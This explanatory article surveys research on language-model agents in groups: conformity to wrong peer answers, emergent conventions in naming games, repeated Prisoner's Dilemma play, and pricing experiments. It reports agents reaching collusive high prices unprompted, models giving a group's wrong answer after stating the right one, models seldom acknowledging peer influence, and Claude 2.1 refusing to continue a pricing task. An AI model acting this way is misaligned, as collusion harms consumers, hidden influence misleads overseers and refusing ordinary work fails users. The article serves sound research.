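# How Language-Model Agents Behave Alone and in Groups, and How Repeated Interaction Leads Them to Coordinate

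## What does it mean for a language-model agent to act differently in a group?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. It becomes an *agent* when someone gives it a role, a prompt and sometimes tools or a record of past events, and treats its outputs as actions, such as a vote, a move in a game, a message to another agent or a change to a file. Shamim Quadir reports in a 2026 release from City St George's, University of London, that organisations in finance, energy, defence and social media already run such agents in groups. Benchmarks and safety tests still mostly examine one model answering on its own. The same model can answer differently once it has seen what other agents said or has played a few rounds with them, so a group of copies can reach an outcome that no test of a single copy indicated.

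### How a model with fixed weights can change its conduct

Training sets a model's weights, the large collection of numbers that turn input text into probabilities. The group experiments change only the model's input, not its weights. An agent that has met other agents has a record of those meetings in its prompt, and a different prompt produces different probabilities.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, print the full prompt for one such experiment, a naming game in which two agents each pick a word. The prompt gives the rules (100 points to both players for the same word, minus 50 for different words) and the aim of collecting as many points as possible. It then lists at most the last five rounds. One line might record that in round 1 Player 1 chose F, Player 2 chose J, and the payoff was −50. The model has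 to answer which action Player 1 should play next. The list of past rounds is the agent's *history*. Apart from a round number and a running score, it is the only difference between an experienced agent and a new one.

The last step is arithmetic. The model computes a score w for each allowed word, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(wᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that makes choices more random as it rises. Flint and colleagues held it at 0.5. When the model chooses between two words, only the difference between their scores matters. Equal scores give 50/50, and a difference of 1 gives about 88/12. So a few lines of history can make an even choice lopsided with only a small change in the scores.

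### Solo choice, response function and group outcome

"Behaves differently in a group" can refer to several quantities, and they come apart in practice.

The simplest comparison is with what the agent does in the *solo condition*, where it sees no peers' answers and no history. In the naming game, this means the list of past rounds is empty. An agent that favours one of two equivalent words here has an individual bias. Flint and colleagues count an agent as neutral if its probabilities are very close to an even split, with a Jensen–Shannon distance (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions) below 0.005. The solo prompt still describes a game with a partner, so the result may not match what a chatbot would say if someone just asked it to pick a word.

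An agent's *response function* is the probability of each action given what the agent has seen of its peers or its history. In the two-word game, each past round has four possible combinations of the agent's word and its partner's, so a memory of up to five rounds can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states, and a solo test measures the agent's response in just one of them.

Nobody could fill in the other 1,364 entries for a person, because that would mean putting the same person through the same encounter many times with no memory of the earlier attempts. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this is routinely done with a language model, by writing the social situation into a prompt and querying the model as often as the estimate requires. Flint and colleagues avoided the repeated queries by reading the probabilities directly from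 the model's scores. To check this on one model, they compared the probabilities with 1,000 freely generated answers for each of 64 histories. Four of the 64 differed at the 5% significance level, which is about what chance alone would produce.

Any measured response function covers only some of the conditions that can affect an agent's answer. The answer can also depend on the agent's persona, its stated incentives and the topic, while *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* varies mainly how many contacts an agent has and how many of them have shared a post. We can infer even less from a single observation, because different mechanisms can produce the same shift, as Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of how physicists model changes of opinion. If someone with a negative view softens after hearing a positive one, they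 may be moving towards the speaker's view, or they may become more positive after any positive message. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing a different message.

Researchers find the group's outcome by running the whole group many times and counting how often each result occurs. In principle, the outcome follows from the response function and the rule for who meets whom, but small errors can matter because each choice becomes part of some agent's history. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) therefore separates predicting single recorded decisions from generating a whole run, where one wrong choice changes later situations.

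### An invented example

Suppose two copies of an agent try to choose the same option, A or B, and remember only the last round. The numbers below are made up.

| The agent's history | Chance that it chooses A |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50 |
| It chose A, its partner chose B | 0.90 |
| It chose B, its partner chose A | 0.80 |
| Both chose A | 1.00 |
| Both chose B | 0.00 |

Alone, this agent chooses A and B equally often. In the first round, the pair matches on A a quarter of the time, matches on B a quarter of the time, and misses half the time. After a miss, one agent has the history in the second row and the other has the history in the third. The probability that both then choose A is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the probability that both choose B is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Otherwise, they miss again and face the same odds. A miss therefore eventually leads to A in 0.72/0.74, or 97%, of cases. Overall,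 the pair settles on A about 74% of the time.

The pair favors one letter because swapping the letters in an agent's history does not simply swap the letters in its answer. A strong lean after a miss is not enough to produce this. If we change the 0.80 to 0.10, the agent nearly always sticks with its own last choice. It then leans heavily after either kind of miss, but the two letters are interchangeable again, and the pair settles on A exactly half the time.

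Real models show the same thing. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents choose between the letters M and Q. The agents showed no statistically significant preference in the first round (p = 0.11, which does not rule out a small one). After two failed rounds, between which the players had switched letters, an agent chose M with probability 0.848. With M and Q swapped throughout that history, an agent that treated the letters alike would choose Q with probability 0.848. The agent actually chose Q with probability 0.451, so M was the more likely choice after both histories.

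### Coordination games and conventions

Researchers like to study these effects in *coordination games*, in which players gain by making matching or compatible choices. This is the payoff table for the naming game, with Player 1's points first in each cell:

| | Player 2 picks F | Player 2 picks J |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks F** | 100, 100 | −50, −50 |
| **Player 1 picks J** | −50, −50 | 100, 100 |

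The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), tried problems of this kind on an admittedly unscientific sample of people. When they had to name heads or tails and would win if their partner named the same one, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When asked where they would meet someone in New York City without communicating beforehand, an absolute majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone picked noon. Schelling called such conspicuous answers focal points. They depend on who the players are, and he suspected that Grand Central was popular because his respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut.

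The philosopher David Lewis made the idea precise in *Convention* (1969). A combination of choices is an equilibrium if no player could have done better by changing their own choice alone. It is a *coordination equilibrium* if no player would have been better off had any one player, including themselves, chosen differently. It is *proper* if each player strictly prefers it to any other outcome they could have reached, given the others' choices. Lewis defines a coordination problem as a situation in which the players' interests mostly coincide and there are at least two proper coordination equilibria. Both 100-point cells above are proper coordination equilibria. The players need not choose the same action. If a telephone call drops, one person must ring back while the other waits, and campers looking for firewood do best if each walks in a different direction.

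A *convention* is one of several equally good patterns of behaviour that a group has come to share. Lewis's definition is stricter. In his first version, everyone conforms to a regularity, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. His later version also requires all this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

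Language-model agents probably don't meet that standard. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) reports that, when asked whether they faced a single player or a whole population, models given the game prompt always answered a single player. It is therefore hard to argue that the agents have expectations about the rest of the group. But philosophers have disputed Lewis's requirements even for human conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) describes Tyler Burge's example of an isolated society whose members believe their language is the only possible one. Burge holds that they still speak it by convention. The behavioural sense is enough for the experiments, and anyone can measure it.

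### Why equally good options leave the outcome to history

In the payoff table, Player 1 should pick F if the chance that Player 2 picks F is above one half, and J if it is below. (The threshold depends on the payoffs. Lewis gives a game in which a player gains 3 by matching on the first option but loses 26 by choosing it alone, so the player needs more than 90% confidence in a match to choose it.) F and J are interchangeable in the table, so it gives Player 1 no reason to think Player 2 is more likely to pick one than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that more reasoning doesn't help either, and that the players must rely on something outside the logic of the game, either their psychology or their experience.

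A language model's individual bias is the nearest thing it has to psychology. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let agents pick any letter of the alphabet, agents with no history overwhelmingly chose "A", much as Schelling's respondents chose heads. When agents choosing alone are split almost evenly, the early rounds break the tie. Two agents happen to match on F, the match enters both their histories, and they become slightly more or less likely to choose F next time, depending on the response function. Lewis described the human version as a loop in which conforming leads people to expect conformity, which leads them to conform again.

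Lewis noticed that a precedent need not be real. If two people have both heard a story about a couple who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street, they may go there when they get separated, even if the story is false. This carries over well to language models because a model's history is also just text. An experimenter can therefore write out a past that never happened and measure how the model responds to it.

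Lewis also saw that precedents can be ambiguous. Suppose I rang you yesterday, we were cut off, and I called back. If you ring me today and we are cut off again, the precedent could favour either me calling back or the original caller calling back. An agent whose history contains a miss faces a similar problem. It could keep its own word or switch to its partner's, and if both agents keep their words, or both switch, they miss again. The same history can lead to either choice, depending on the agent's response function, which can differ between models.

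### How a group can differ from its members

The invented agent shows how a group can strengthen a preference, create one or reverse one. Keep its responses to past rounds as they were and change only its solo choice:

| Chance of choosing A when alone | Chance that the pair settles on A |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 |

In the top row, the pair strengthens a preference that the agents already have alone. In the middle row, the pair develops a preference that neither agent has alone. In the bottom row, each agent alone favours B, but the pair usually ends on A. Flint and colleagues also found this reversal in groups of real models.

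Strengthening is the least surprising of these, since it can happen even when members don't influence each other. If three agents each independently vote for A with probability 0.6, A wins the majority 64.8% of the time. So a group that favors an option more strongly than its members do is weak evidence that they respond to each other. The evidence is much better when the group favors one option although its members are truly neutral and the game treats the options alike.

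Flint and colleagues call all three kinds of gap collective misalignment. As Quadir notes, the term refers to a mismatch between what agents prefer individually and what the group settles on within the game, not to a departure from human values.

A group can also differ from its members without any change in their preferences. When each of Lewis's campers takes a different direction, they stop covering the same ground and collect wood faster, but if they all go, nobody watches the fire. Something similar could happen when one agent writes a program, another tests it and a third approves its release. Each may do its part properly, but none is assigned to check whether the whole program is safe to run.

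Experiments on these effects use three main settings, which differ in what goes into the prompt. In the first, an agent sees its peers' answers to a question before giving its own. In repeated play, agents play the same game together over many rounds, and their own choices make up the history in their prompts. In teamwork, agents share a task, often with separate roles, and each works from the messages and files that the others produce. The solo comparison is simplest when agents only see answers, because the experimenter can remove the peers and keep the question the same. It is harder to set up for a team, because an agent working alone has to do the whole job, which no team member had to do.

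## Does an agent change its answer when it sees its peers' answers?

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch put each volunteer in a group with seven to nine other people for a supposed vision test. Each person said aloud which of three lines was as long as a target line. The others were secretly working for Asch. They answered first, and on some trials they all named the same, clearly wrong line. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani report in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) that volunteers went along with them on about 32% of those trials. When one of the others gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives Asch's error rates as 2.8% against one opponent, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three, where the effect levelled off.

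To run the experiment on a language model, researchers first ask it a question with no peers in the prompt. If it answers correctly, they ask again and include a list of peers' answers that all name the same wrong option. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switches to the peers' answer. The researchers usually make up the peers' answers instead of collecting them from other agents. Soffer and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, since a model receives other agents' answers as text anyway. However, this method can't measure how the model affects its peers.

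An agent can change its answer without conforming to its peers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) asked four small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to reconsider their answers after six peers had all said they were unsure. The models changed 25.3% of their answers, although no peer had suggested an answer. A study that counts every change, rather than only moves to the peers' answer, can therefore overstate conformity.

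### BenchForm

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built BenchForm, an early benchmark with 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions and five protocols, and ran 11 models on it. In the Raw protocol, the model answers alone. In the other four, it answers last in a group of seven, after six scripted peers. Two of these four also put earlier rounds of discussion in the prompt, in which the peers were always right or always wrong, and the model isn't told which.

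The percentages below are the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly in the group.

| Protocol | Peers in earlier rounds | Peers in the final round | Llama3-70B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong Guidance | No earlier rounds | Wrong | 14.7% | 28.9% |
| Trust | Right | Wrong | 44.4% | 30.5% |
| Doubt | Wrong | Right | 69.9% | 30.0% |

In the remaining protocol, Correct Guidance, there are no earlier rounds and the peers give the right answer. Llama3-70B then correctly answered 35.9% of the questions it had got wrong alone.

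Wrong Guidance is the protocol closest to Asch's experiment, and Llama3-70B did fairly well on it. Its 69.9% conformity rate comes from the Doubt protocol, in which the model gives the correct answer alone, then abandons it when its peers give the same answer. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, although the model is moving away from its peers. They think it learned to doubt them from their earlier mistakes.

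This also affects how to read their result on majority size. When they cut the majority in the Doubt protocol from six to three, Llama3-70B's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6%. But they kept six peers in the prompt and had the other three do the reverse, answering correctly in the earlier rounds and wrongly in the last. The group was then evenly split instead of unanimous, and its earlier answers were a mix of right and wrong instead of a record of mistakes. The result is good evidence that a divided group affects Llama3-70B less than a united one, but it doesn't show whether three united peers have less influence than six. Qwen2-72B's rate instead rose from about 30% to 39.9% when one of the six peers departed from the majority.

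### Models that pass a visual test alone

*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026), a preprint, tested 12 open-weight models that can read images. Each image showed a reference and two options, A and B, and the model had to pick the option that matched the reference in line length, colour or number of dots. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), a PsyPost news article partly about this preprint, reported that the models passed the test alone. The prompt then included up to ten replies from other participants, all wrong. Every model became more likely to give the wrong answer, and some did so almost every time.

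The solo scores are perfect partly because the researchers kept only images that the model got right with certainty when alone. That selection suits this comparison, because any error the model makes after seeing peers' answers must come from what the peers added to the prompt.

Ten replies of "B" might still make "B" more likely without any social influence, just because language models tend to continue repeated text. Copying of this kind would also explain why, as Bellina and colleagues point out, the effect almost vanished when half the replies were correct, since the prompt would then contain as many As as Bs. Copying alone would not explain their experiments with labels, which are better evidence of social influence. Models followed the same replies more when the prompt attributed them to scientists, judges or policemen, and less when it attributed them to children or chatbots.

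In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave three open-weight models a written version of Asch's line task in which five peers agreed on a wrong answer. None of the models followed the peers in 120 trials. When Bose told the models that they were taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment, two still almost never followed the peers, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B did so 83.3% of the time. In some replies, it stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer anyway. Asch's experiment appears often in the text that models train on, so gpt-oss-120B may have reproduced the famous result or taken the name as an instruction to conform. Experiments that mention Asch in the prompt may therefore measure how a model responds to his name rather than to its peers.

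### When the peers are the same kind of model

In a real team of agents, the peers are often copies of one model, and the prompt may say so. Soffer and colleagues tested whether such information affects a model's answers, using 12 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and nine tasks, including line judgement, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. When the prompt didn't mention groups, the models followed their peers on 13.3% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. The researchers then used the prompt to assign the model to a group and label each peer as a member of that group or another.

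| Groups in the prompt | Wrong peers from the model's own group | Wrong peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Agents clearly conformed less when their peers were labelled GPT. They conformed about three points more when peers were labelled as their own model family, but this rise is not statistically significant (p = 0.086). It becomes significant if we leave out Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed far more than the others without labels and less under every label, but dropping a model after seeing the results makes this weak evidence. People react much more strongly to whether their peers belong to their own group. In a 1990 study that Soffer and colleagues used as their template, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the wrong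 answer came from people's own group, and fell to 8% when it came from another.

The result was worse when one peer from the other group answered correctly. The average rate was 21.4% with that peer and six wrong peers from the model's own group, compared with 16.7% when all seven were wrong. So in a team that mixes models from several companies, an agent that spots an error and objects could reinforce the error if the prompt marks that agent as an outsider.

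### Frontier models and answers they might have given anyway

Most of these experiments used small or older models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled in the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. For a sentence about the destruction of the rainforest, GPT-6 Luna's most frequent word was "relentless". Each model then chose among two candidate words and two unrelated fillers. It did so 100 times alone and 100 times after 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the candidate that it chose less often alone.

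When a model chose between two words it had often written itself, seeing ten peers choose one of them raised that word's share of the model's answers by 49 percentage points on average. One peer raised it by 22 points. When the choice was between the model's favourite word and one it had never written, the shift with ten peers was 30 points if the unwritten word was close in meaning to the favourite, 24 if it was somewhat close, and 0 if it was far. For words the models had often written themselves, the shift ranged across models from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

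The softmax formula suggests a simple reason why the models mostly moved to answers near their own. Suppose peers add a fixed amount to the score of their answer. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, measured such an amount for Llama 3.3 70B on yes/no questions about a short text. When the prompt reported that nine other language models had all given the wrong answer, the gap between the scores of "yes" and "no" moved towards that answer by 3.70 on average. The same shift has very different effects depending on where the model starts:

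| Chance of the peers' answer when alone | Chance after a shift of 3.70 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 95% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% |

This is only a rough approximation, because real shifts will vary from question to question. It would also explain why Llama 3.3 70B didn't change its answer when it saw those of Bose's five peers. If a model is confident enough about which line is longer, peers can shift its scores a good deal without changing its answer. A solo test that records only the answer wouldn't show how close the model was to switching.

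This explanation also fits the finding that models conform more on harder questions. As Bellina and colleagues made the colours in their images more alike, Qwen2.5 32B followed its peers more at almost every step. They found no consistent effect of the model's confidence, but they measured confidence by the raw score of the correct letter, whereas this explanation depends on that letter's lead over the other one. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), as Soffer and colleagues summarise it, did find that models conformed more when they had been less confident at first.

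### Does the size of the majority matter?

The experiments seem to disagree about whether influence keeps growing as more peers are added. Bellina and colleagues found that most of their models conformed more as the group grew to ten, while a few of the larger models levelled off at three or four, like Asch's volunteers. Bajaj and Tiganj also found more influence with larger groups, up to nine, the largest size they tried. For Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's frontier models, the average shift grew up to five peers, then changed by less than three points between five and ten. One of these models, GPT-6 Sol, shifted less with ten peers than with five.

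The findings differ partly because the studies define "size" differently. These three studies added more peers who agreed with each other. Weng and colleagues kept the number of peers fixed and moved some to the other side, which also changed the balance of opinion. Qu and colleagues varied how many of six peers gave an answer, but split the answers evenly between right and wrong. Their models changed more answers as more peers responded (25.3% with none, 34.9% with all six), but had no majority to follow.

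Some levelling off is also unavoidable, because a probability can't go above 100%. Once five peers have moved Gemini 3.8 Flash most of the way, the next five have little left to do. Beyond that, the studies used different models and tasks, and nobody has varied these one at a time. The numbers so far suggest that going from one peer to about five matters for most models, and that further peers matter only for some. (*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) weighs the pull of the majority, or majority force, against an agent's own bias.)

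The effect of dissent among the peers also depends on the model. When Soffer and colleagues let one of the seven unlabelled peers give the correct answer, average conformity barely changed, from 13.3% to 14.1%. But in models with at least 27 billion parameters, conformity fell slightly with the first correct peer and kept falling with each one added, from 7.1% with none to 0.2% with five. In smaller models, it fell sharply only as the correct peers approached a majority. Bellina and colleagues had found that even 20% correct replies markedly reduced conformity in Qwen2.5 32B. That model also has more than 27 billion parameters, so the two studies may not conflict.

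### When is it sensible to follow peers?

Peers' answers are evidence that an agent should use to update its own. On a yes/no question, if an independent peer is right with probability q, the agent should multiply the odds of that peer's answer by q/(1 − q). Suppose an agent is 90% sure of "yes" (odds of 9 to 1) and its peers are right 70% of the time. Each peer who says "no" multiplies the odds of "no" by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Two such peers multiply them by about 5.4, which is less than 9, so the agent should keep its answer. Three multiply them by about 12.7, so it should switch.

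That only works if the peers make their mistakes independently. If the three peers are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, their answers count as one answer, and the agent should stick with "yes" however many copies disagree.

By this standard, models don't obviously defer too much. Llama 3.3 70B and the other models that Bajaj and Tiganj tested answered about 88% of the reading questions correctly when alone. One independent peer with that accuracy should shift the score gap by the logarithm of 0.88/0.12, or about 2. The measured shift from nine language models was 3.70, which is what just under two such peers should produce. That is far too small if the nine are independent, but reasonable if they share most of their errors. The shift was 7.97 when the prompt called the nine "domain experts". The peers' answers in this experiment were right only half the time under either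 label, but a model can't infer that from a single prompt.

Other results are harder to defend as use of evidence. Being in Group Green has no bearing on someone's ability to do a logic puzzle, yet models largely ignored peers with that label. This made them more accurate, but only because the peers were always wrong. Most of Bellina and colleagues' models also conformed more when the prompt said that other participants would see their answer. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, where they want to fit in. A model has no reputation to protect, so it probably learned this behavior from human text or later training. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model became far less confident than an ideal observer would be when advice contradicted its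 first answer and the prompt no longer showed that answer.

Qu and colleagues asked whether peers do more harm than good, and concluded that a model is easier to mislead than to correct. Their models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered 2,500 questions and then saw six peers' answers. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six gave the same wrong answer instead, the share of right answers that the models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six were right, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose from 32.7% to 51.5%.

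The baseline exaggerates the difference, though. In the baseline, the right answer has three votes and no wrong answer has more than one, so the 32.7% already includes much of the benefit of correct peers. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, almost always followed its peers, whether they were right or wrong. It gave up 95.5% of its right answers when all its peers were wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones when they were all right. Questions that a model got wrong alone are also likely to be harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge.

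Peers can do harm even when the model's first answer was wrong. When six peers agreed on a wrong answer, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to match it. This does not lower accuracy on that question, but it turns scattered errors, which a vote might outweigh, into a shared one. Soffer and colleagues recommend having every agent commit to an answer before it sees any others, and combining those first answers before any discussion.

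### What reasoning before answering changes

Telling a model to explain its reasoning before it answers usually makes it harder to mislead. In an experiment by Soffer and colleagues, this instruction cut conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of group labels. In an experiment by Qu and colleagues, it cut the share of right answers that models abandoned when their peers were unanimously wrong from 63.9% to 36.5%.

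However, it also made their models less likely to accept a correction. The model's first answer and reasoning stayed in the prompt when it answered again, so if the reasoning was wrong, the prompt contained an argument for the mistake but only the letter of each peer's answer. Soffer and colleagues could not have detected this effect, because they asked the question again without showing the model its earlier answer and counted only questions that the model had got right alone.

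Asking the model to reconsider after it has answered does not reliably help either. Qu and colleagues found that models mostly returned to their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. The share of right answers they abandoned fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, but the share of wrong answers they corrected also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%. In Weng and colleagues' Trust protocol, a request to double-check cut Llama3-70B's conformity rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%, because Qwen2-72B tended to drop its own answer and join the majority.

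The reasons a model gives do not reliably show whether its peers influenced it. When Weng and colleagues asked the models about answers that the group had changed, Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260.

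## How do two agents adjust to each other over repeated rounds?

When researchers script the peers' answers, the agent cannot influence what its peers do next. In a repeated game, it can influence its partner because each player sees the other's past moves. A player can reward or punish its partner for those moves, or use them to predict the partner's next one.

Rewards and punishments matter most in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this version, as in the tables below, Player 1's points come first:

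| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does (10 instead of 8, or 5 instead of 0). Over several rounds, defecting may score less because the other player can retaliate. A player who defects against a cooperating partner gains 2 points but loses 3 points, compared with mutual cooperation, in each later round in which both defect, so one round of retaliation outweighs the gain. However, nobody can retaliate after the last round, so two selfish players who know when the game ends will both defect in that round. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

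Prediction matters more in the Battle of the Sexes. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet:

| | Player 2 picks football | Player 2 picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

If both players choose football ten times, Player 1 gets 100 points and Player 2 gets 70. If they take turns getting their preferred option, each gets 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85. The total is 170 either way, so taking turns only divides the points equally. They lose points when their choices don't match, and to take turns they both need to know whose turn it is.

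### Ten rounds with GPT-4

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play these games for ten rounds and stated the number of rounds in the prompt. They posted the first version in May 2023, when most such studies used single rounds, and published the final version in 2025. GPT-4, which is now an old model, played best.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a copy of itself and with a script that always cooperated. When another script defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. A player using it cooperates until its partner defects, then never cooperates again.

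GPT-4 was unforgiving, but "selfish," the other word Akata and colleagues use for it, does not fit well. A selfish player would also have defected against the script that always cooperated, scoring 100 instead of 80. Against the script that defected only in round 1, refusing to forgive raised GPT-4's score from 72 to 90, because the script never retaliated, and lowered the script's score from 82 to 10.

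In the Battle of the Sexes, one scripted partner alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. People often settle on this pattern when they play the game. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so the two matched in only five rounds. It scored 50, but would have scored 85 if it had alternated too. Insisting on one option can work if the partner eventually gives in, but this script kept alternating.

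When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the script's next move, it answered correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when the prompt described a game between two other players. They then prompted GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this prompt, GPT-4 took turns with the script from round 5, which works out to 71 points.

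When two copies of GPT-4 both used the new prompt, they chose the same option in every round, up from 60%, but it was always the one Player 1 preferred. Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched GPT-4's choice more often and scored higher when it used the new prompt.

### Longer games against random opponents

Ten rounds give an agent little time to learn how its partner behaves. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in a Prisoner's Dilemma lasting 100 rounds. The researchers first checked that the models understood the game by asking, for example, what the lowest payoff was or what each player had done in round 5. They then had the models play against opponents that cooperated at random, and varied the probability of cooperation.

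Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 all tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do, and were especially forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the opponent always cooperated. So not all language models are as unforgiving as GPT-4.

A random opponent doesn't respond to rewards or punishments, so an agent earns the most by always defecting. By that standard, Llama 3 played best. The experiment shows how models react to a partner's record, but not whether they can get a partner to cooperate.

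### One seller, then two

Two shops that sell similar goods also face a Prisoner's Dilemma. They earn more if both charge high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave this problem to pairs of GPT-4 agents for 300 rounds. Before setting a price, each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written in the previous round. The instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit. They did not suggest colluding or specify a last round, and the agents could not send each other messages.

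The agents did not know how prices affected sales. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 100 × exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

This is the softmax formula again, with customers choosing between two shops and buying nothing. Each unit costs the seller 1, so its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. At a price of 1.47, neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. This is the competitive price. Someone who owned both shops would charge 1.92, the monopoly price. The formula gives these profits per round for one seller:

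| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.47** | 22.3 | 36.8 |
| **Seller charges 1.92** | 11.8 | 33.8 |

Fish and colleagues first tested each of five models as the only seller in a market. GPT-4 found the most profitable price within 100 rounds in all three of its runs. The other four models never found it, and Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs. This test shows that GPT-4 can find a good price, but not whether it would undercut a competitor, since it had none.

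For the pairs, Fish and colleagues used two prompts, here called the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt, that differed in only a few lines. The profit prompt repeated the goal of making a profit and told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

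Over the last 50 rounds, prices were generally above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the undercutting prompt and were clearly higher with the profit prompt, where they sometimes exceeded the monopoly price and total profits came close to the maximum. The agents learned nothing new from the undercutting prompt's remark about selling more. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, they said yes 20 times out of 20 with either prompt.

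Newer models also price this way. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues also found high prices in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), mainly using Gemini 3 Flash. When all customers bought from the cheaper seller, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. In a single run of such a market with GPT-5.6 Terra, both sellers charged the maximum price in almost every round.

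Fish and colleagues call this "autonomous algorithmic collusion", meaning that learning algorithms produce high prices without anyone designing them to. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law.

### Do the agents punish price cuts?

Sellers may keep prices high because they expect that cutting them would start a price war. GPT-4's notes seldom mentioned price wars (239 of 88,419 sentences), but nearly all of those sentences were about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. When they used a sentence about undercutting, the price fell by 0.038. Both versions erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure can't explain why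 prices moved in opposite directions.

There is less evidence that the agents punish price cuts. With the profit prompt, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other's price was about 0.01 lower in the next round. If that pattern held, even a permanent cut of 0.10 would eventually lower the other's price by only about 0.02. A seller whose rival charges 1.92 could drop its own price to 1.66 and earn about 41 per round instead of 33.8, and it would keep most of that gain if the rival responded this weakly. A large cut might provoke a stronger reaction than the price changes in these runs did, but the retaliation that Fish and colleagues measured is too small to explain the high prices.

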